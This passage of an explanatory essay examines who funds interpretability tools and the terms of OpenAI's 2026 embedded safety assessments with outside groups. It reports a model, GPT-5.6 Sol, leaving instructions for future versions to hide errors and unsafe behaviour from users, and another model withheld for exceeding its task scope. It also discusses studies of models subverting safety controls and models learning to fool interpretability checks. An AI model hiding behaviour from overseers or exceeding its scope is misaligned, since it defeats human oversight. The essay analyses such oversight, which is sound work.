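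Ai2 had published a standard set of tests and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with Ai2's official model. This comparison is stronger evidence than finding suspicious examples and assuming they caused a problem. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher who also teaches at the University of California, San Diego, said "we didn't have to guess" which parts of training caused an effect.

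The method also revealed a change that nobody had thought to test for. After preference training, Olmo was more likely to comply with a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This change is harmless, but the same method might reveal a more serious one that safety tests designed in advance would miss.

Goodfire could not have done this study on a closed model unless the developer gave it the training data and earlier checkpoints. An ordinary open-weight model such as Llama would not have been enough either, because researchers can examine what it learned but can't trace a behaviour to a particular preference pair if Meta keeps the pairs private.

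The arrangement gave Ai2 an analysis of faults in its data and good publicity for its models. Goodfire got a realistic setting in which to develop a method that it then put into Silico, its commercial product. Other companies and nonprofits can still use the same data, but a nonprofit's spending on open data helped a company build a product that outsiders may have to pay for.

### Who pays for which part of the work

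Companies pay for some of the most expensive first releases of open tools, and individuals or small grants have paid for some of the most widely used software. These cases do not support the simple claim that nonprofits build open tools because companies won't.

| Tool | Who paid for the first release | Who has kept it usable |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nanda wrote it while working independently | Individual maintainers, with some donations |
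| Neuronpedia | Small donations | Its developers, with grants from several funds |
| Llama autoencoders | Goodfire | Little maintenance needed, but Goodfire closed its related service |
| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic | Neuronpedia hosts a browser version |
| Olmo and its training data | Ai2 | Ai2 |

The case for donations is stronger for maintaining tools than for building them, because a company gets much less publicity from fixing a stranger's bug three years after a release than from the release itself. A company may still maintain a free tool that its own researchers use or that attracts customers. Transluce has a similar reason to maintain Docent, which may help it earn revenue. TransformerLens is harder to fund this way because its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying.

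Documentation has also depended on people outside the companies. Nanda recorded tutorials, Callum McDougall wrote ARENA's exercises, and the maintainers wrote the migration guide. A change such as version 3.0 makes parts of the tutorials out of date. Someone also has to keep answering users' questions. Meyer volunteered to do this on Slack, and Larson invites users to book a call with him. Neither arrangement can grow much without money for more staff.

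Donors also have reasons to neglect this work. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of Neuronpedia's supporters, is closing after making more than 820 grants averaging a little over $40,000. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and concentrates on early-stage projects. The new fund accepts applications from existing organizations with new ideas, so a proposal like Meyer's rebuild of TransformerLens might qualify, but a proposal to spend several years fixing bugs and answering questions would fit less well. Its typical grants, which are below $150,000, would still cover two years at Meyer's 2025 rate.

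An established nonprofit could maintain the library more reliably. One full-time engineer at the bottom of Transluce's salary range would cost about 2 percent of the $11 million it hoped to raise. The engineer could test large models, keep old experiments working and train a successor before leaving. If nobody pays for this, the MIT licence still allows any user to copy the code and continue developing it, though that person would need time to learn how it works.

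## Nonprofits and a company inside OpenAI: the assessments of November 2026

TransformerLens and similar tools work only on models that researchers can run themselves, so outsiders need OpenAI's permission to look inside its models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI gave four groups limited permission. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company and study its models and safety checks. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Goodfire and Apollo are public benefit corporations with venture investors.

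Since GPT-4, outsiders had tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release, according to the company's *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, they studied deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things.

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing a finished model often came too late. It could not have caught problems like the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

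The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic.

### What each group agreed to do

OpenAI agreed to different terms with each group. The table draws on press reports, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI's announcement, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. The agreements may specify the terms marked "unconfirmed".

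| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models undermine safety controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Unconfirmed | Six weeks from early December | Unconfirmed |
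| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints, data, code and monitoring records | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI approves the assessors | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed |
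| Main audience | The public | Unconfirmed | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Unconfirmed | One report, without results on internal-only models | Some findings |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Unconfirmed | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unconfirmed |

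Apollo will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the safety controls on itself or its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an example found by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can examine reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received, and question partly trained versions.

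METR will study misaligned behaviour in a single run, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can choose what to investigate within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Six people working for four months is two years of work for one person, or about 500 working days. By comparison, Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. They had too much material to read in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

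### Transluce's report for the public

Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses during post-training to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Transluce will examine how well the tests work and how much they cover. If the tests covered half of the situations in which a model deceives people, and caught 80 percent of the deceptions in them, they would catch only 40 percent of all deceptions. OpenAI could easily measure the 80 percent and overlook the missing half, so an outsider with different ideas about what to test could be very useful.

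Transluce will get some material that outsiders rarely see, including raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It can bring some of its own software, and Docent, its tool for analysing transcripts, seems well suited to this work. Transluce can also ask for more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

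Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, so its donors, and customers for its other work, pay for the researchers' time. Transluce has not said how many people it is sending, but at its advertised salaries, four people would cost between $115,000 and $230,000 for the six weeks from early December to mid-January. Christmas and New Year will probably take up some of that time.

Refusing payment gives Transluce one less reason to please OpenAI. It still has a reason to want to be invited back, since the two organizations plan a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The follow-up is supposed to cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions, but the details are not final.

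Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not be able to show the redacted evidence, but it can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The other restriction, which is harder to work around, is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, and it will have access to at least one. This could keep the most worrying findings from the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that OpenAI will not release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Nobody has confirmed that Transluce will study that model. But under these terms, if OpenAI decided not to release a dangerous model, Transluce could not publish what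 it had found about it.

The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions there. OpenAI's managers therefore cannot keep bad news from the committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so reporting to it is a poor substitute for publication.

### Goodfire's service to OpenAI's researchers

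Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own interpretability platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. IT之家, summarizing Goodfire's announcement, says the focus is model forensics. Goodfire will examine the computations inside a model during training, looking for known risks and for anomalies that ordinary monitoring might miss.

This access is valuable to Goodfire because it has done most of its published work on open-weight models and can now test whether its methods work on some of the most capable closed models.

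OpenAI calls its own researchers the primary audience for Goodfire's work and says they will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses. Neither statement commits Goodfire to a public judgement of OpenAI's models or specifies who decides which findings to publish.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. Neither OpenAI's description of the task, as quoted by Mowshowitz, nor IT之家's summary of Goodfire's announcement mentions a fee. A paid contract is plausible because Goodfire sells this kind of work and OpenAI reportedly suggested a commercial arrangement as an alternative to the takeover it proposed in the summer. But Goodfire could also have agreed to work for free, because experience with a frontier developer's training runs would improve its products and impress other customers. Goodfire could settle the question with a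 statement as short as Transluce's.

### Whether legal form explains the difference

Transluce is a charity and Goodfire is a company, which could explain the contrast, but they have also agreed to do different jobs. A public report has to contain enough evidence for outsiders to judge it, and the developer will want to remove its own secrets before publication. Advice to engineers on fixing a training run has to arrive quickly and can be full of those secrets, so there may never be a public version. These differences would remain if Transluce and Goodfire swapped jobs.

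Apollo has been a company since January 2026, but its terms resemble Transluce's much more than Goodfire's. It will publish two reports setting out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redaction affects that conclusion. Apollo calls these rights to describe the conditions of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers them essential.

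METR is the opposite case, a nonprofit that did a job whose results went mainly to the developer. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose those redactions. These terms were stricter than the ones Apollo later obtained, though some secrecy was reasonable because a detailed list of security holes could help an attacker.

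| | Results mainly for the public | Results mainly for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests | METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring |
| Company | Apollo's study of subversion | Goodfire's work on training runs |

Each column contains a nonprofit and a company, which suggests that the task influences publication more than legal form does, though four cases are too few to prove it. Apollo was a nonprofit until recently and may have kept its old habits. METR and Redwood began their review before Altman's promise and said they expected greater transparency in future, so they might have obtained better terms in November. The publication terms for METR's new assessment would be a further test, but they are unconfirmed.

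Legal form still affects the assessors' incentives. Transluce can ask donors to cover its costs, whereas Apollo's and Goodfire's investors will eventually expect revenue. Apollo also offers monitoring software, and one of its four questions for OpenAI is whether anyone would detect a model's subversive reasoning. A critical answer could increase demand for that software, but Apollo could also lose a large customer. OpenAI could still try to buy Goodfire. Better rules on redaction would not remove these conflicts of interest.

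### Criticism of the access

All four assessments give outsiders less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention conversations with its researchers only for Apollo and Transluce. Von Arx also objected that none of the groups has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another.

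Under Apollo's rules, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo is also restricted in how it can use what employees say. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. But the engineer knows that OpenAI has a list of everyone who was allowed to talk, and could be less frank as a result.

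According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. He writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and that the firings could make other employees more cautious. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

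METR also got less than it had asked for. In October it proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

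Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its argument is strong on the choice of evidence but applies less well to the conclusions, because OpenAI cannot dictate those to Transluce or Apollo.

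OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

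Developers also have a legitimate fear that outside evaluators could take secrets to competitors, a concern CNA mentions in its report on the earlier review. OpenAI has particular reason to worry because Anthropic, its main rival, owns shares in Goodfire, and Anthropic's employees gave Transluce nearly a third of its 2025 revenue. This could justify keeping assessors out of most of Slack, but it is a weaker reason for keeping them out of the channels where employees discuss the training run or test that the assessors are studying.

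On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this. It isn't clear whether these limits are new or are the ones Apollo announced in November, which restrict the study to agreed claims, models and periods.

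Such limits matter much more if Apollo finds nothing. One confirmed case of subversion would show that it happens, wherever Apollo found it. But suppose OpenAI's internal use of its models falls into 100 periods, five of them contain subversion, and Apollo examines ten chosen at random. The chance that it sees none of the five is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

Apollo would miss all of the subversion 58 percent of the time, even if it overlooked nothing in the periods it examined. If OpenAI chose the periods, that chance could be higher or lower, and readers could not calculate it. Apollo will therefore need to state in its public reports exactly what it examined and who selected it.

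### Whether Goodfire is doing contract work

Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's part "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He approves of all four choices and is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability, but he doubts whether this part of the programme belongs with independent assessments.

The description of the task largely supports him. Goodfire will use its commercial platform to help a developer improve its product, and the developer's employees will be the main readers of the results. Mother Jones calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, partly because neither company has defined "deep access".

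In Goodfire's defence, it may not be receiving any money, and it has said it will publish findings, which ordinary contractors seldom do. The work could also make the models safer even if the public learns little about it. If Goodfire notices during training that a model is starting to hide its intentions, OpenAI can respond long before a public report on a finished model would have appeared. The other groups also help OpenAI. Transluce says it will provide insights to the company as well as to the public, and OpenAI says the findings of METR and Redwood's earlier review helped it strengthen its safeguards.

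None of this makes Goodfire's work an independent check. For that, Goodfire would need the right to publish unfavourable results and the right to say what OpenAI had refused to show it. Apollo and Transluce have both rights. Goodfire may have negotiated similar ones privately, but outsiders can't rely on them without knowing they exist.

Combining these tasks would be a problem even with good publication terms. If Goodfire helps to correct a model's behaviour during training and then reports on how well aligned the model is, it is partly judging its own work. The correction could also teach the model to look better to the tools Goodfire uses to inspect it, which is a concern in the dispute about training on interpretability signals. OpenAI could avoid the problem by having another group examine any model that Goodfire has helped to train.

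### Audits required by law

OpenAI can end or narrow these pilots at any time. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits.

A legal requirement for audits shifts the cost from donors to the developer. At present, Transluce's donors pay the salaries of people who examine OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI could easily afford to. The donors decide each year whether to continue, and the number of assessments depends on how much they give. Under a legal requirement, the developer needs an audit just as it needs a tax return, so it can budget for the cost, and an auditor can hire staff expecting to have the work again the following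 year.

Apollo's pilot gives a rough idea of the price of a serious audit. Two years of one person's work would cost $500,000 to $1 million at the salaries Transluce advertises. Doubling this to cover benefits, management, software and insurance gives $1 million to $2 million. If the law covered eight developers and each bought one audit a year, they would spend $8 million to $16 million annually. The number of developers and the doubling are assumptions, and the price could be several times higher if the audits had to cover every important model.

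A market of that size would matter much more to Transluce than to Goodfire. Transluce hoped to raise $11 million from donors for one year, so even a third of the business would make a large difference to it, and required audits could support roughly one nonprofit of its size. For Goodfire, the entire market would bring in at most about 1 percent of its $1.25 billion valuation each year, far too little to justify what its investors paid.

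Apollo seems best placed to enter this market. It became a company partly because it expected demand for evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve, and it will have four months' experience inside OpenAI. METR has experience there too. Transluce has never done a paid evaluation, so it would have to change its practice. A nonprofit's independence policy may also limit how many audits it can accept. Under a cap like FAR.AI's 10 percent, a nonprofit with $11 million from other sources could take only about $1.2 million from developers, roughly the price of one audit at the low end of the range.

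Large accounting firms could also compete. They have long experience of checking whether companies follow written rules, and they can afford the insurance and lawyers that such work requires. They know much less about neural networks, but they can hire specialists or subcontract the technical part. How much technical help they would need depends on what the auditors have to check. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, a check that Mowshowitz finds missing from OpenAI's programme, much of the work is reading documents and interviewing staff, and interpretability laboratories would have little advantage. Their advantage would be much larger if auditors had to examine the models themselves.

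Security companies that already test AI models are another possibility, but their record is mixed. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at one of them, Irregular, led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Goodfire and Transluce could earn money from audits by selling tools to auditors. An auditor could use Transluce's Docent to read thousands of agent transcripts, or Goodfire's platform if it had access to a model's activations. Selling tools would suit Goodfire better than auditing, because it wants developers as customers. US law already prevents accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would force Goodfire to choose, for each developer, between helping with training and auditing its models.

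Developers' freedom to choose their auditors could matter more than any of this. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer one that charges little, asks for few records and rarely finds anything. Such an auditor could take business from Apollo or Transluce by being less thorough. Minimum conditions for access and publication would make this harder. AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI, could be a starting point, though competitors might object to Transluce's leading role in the group that wrote it.
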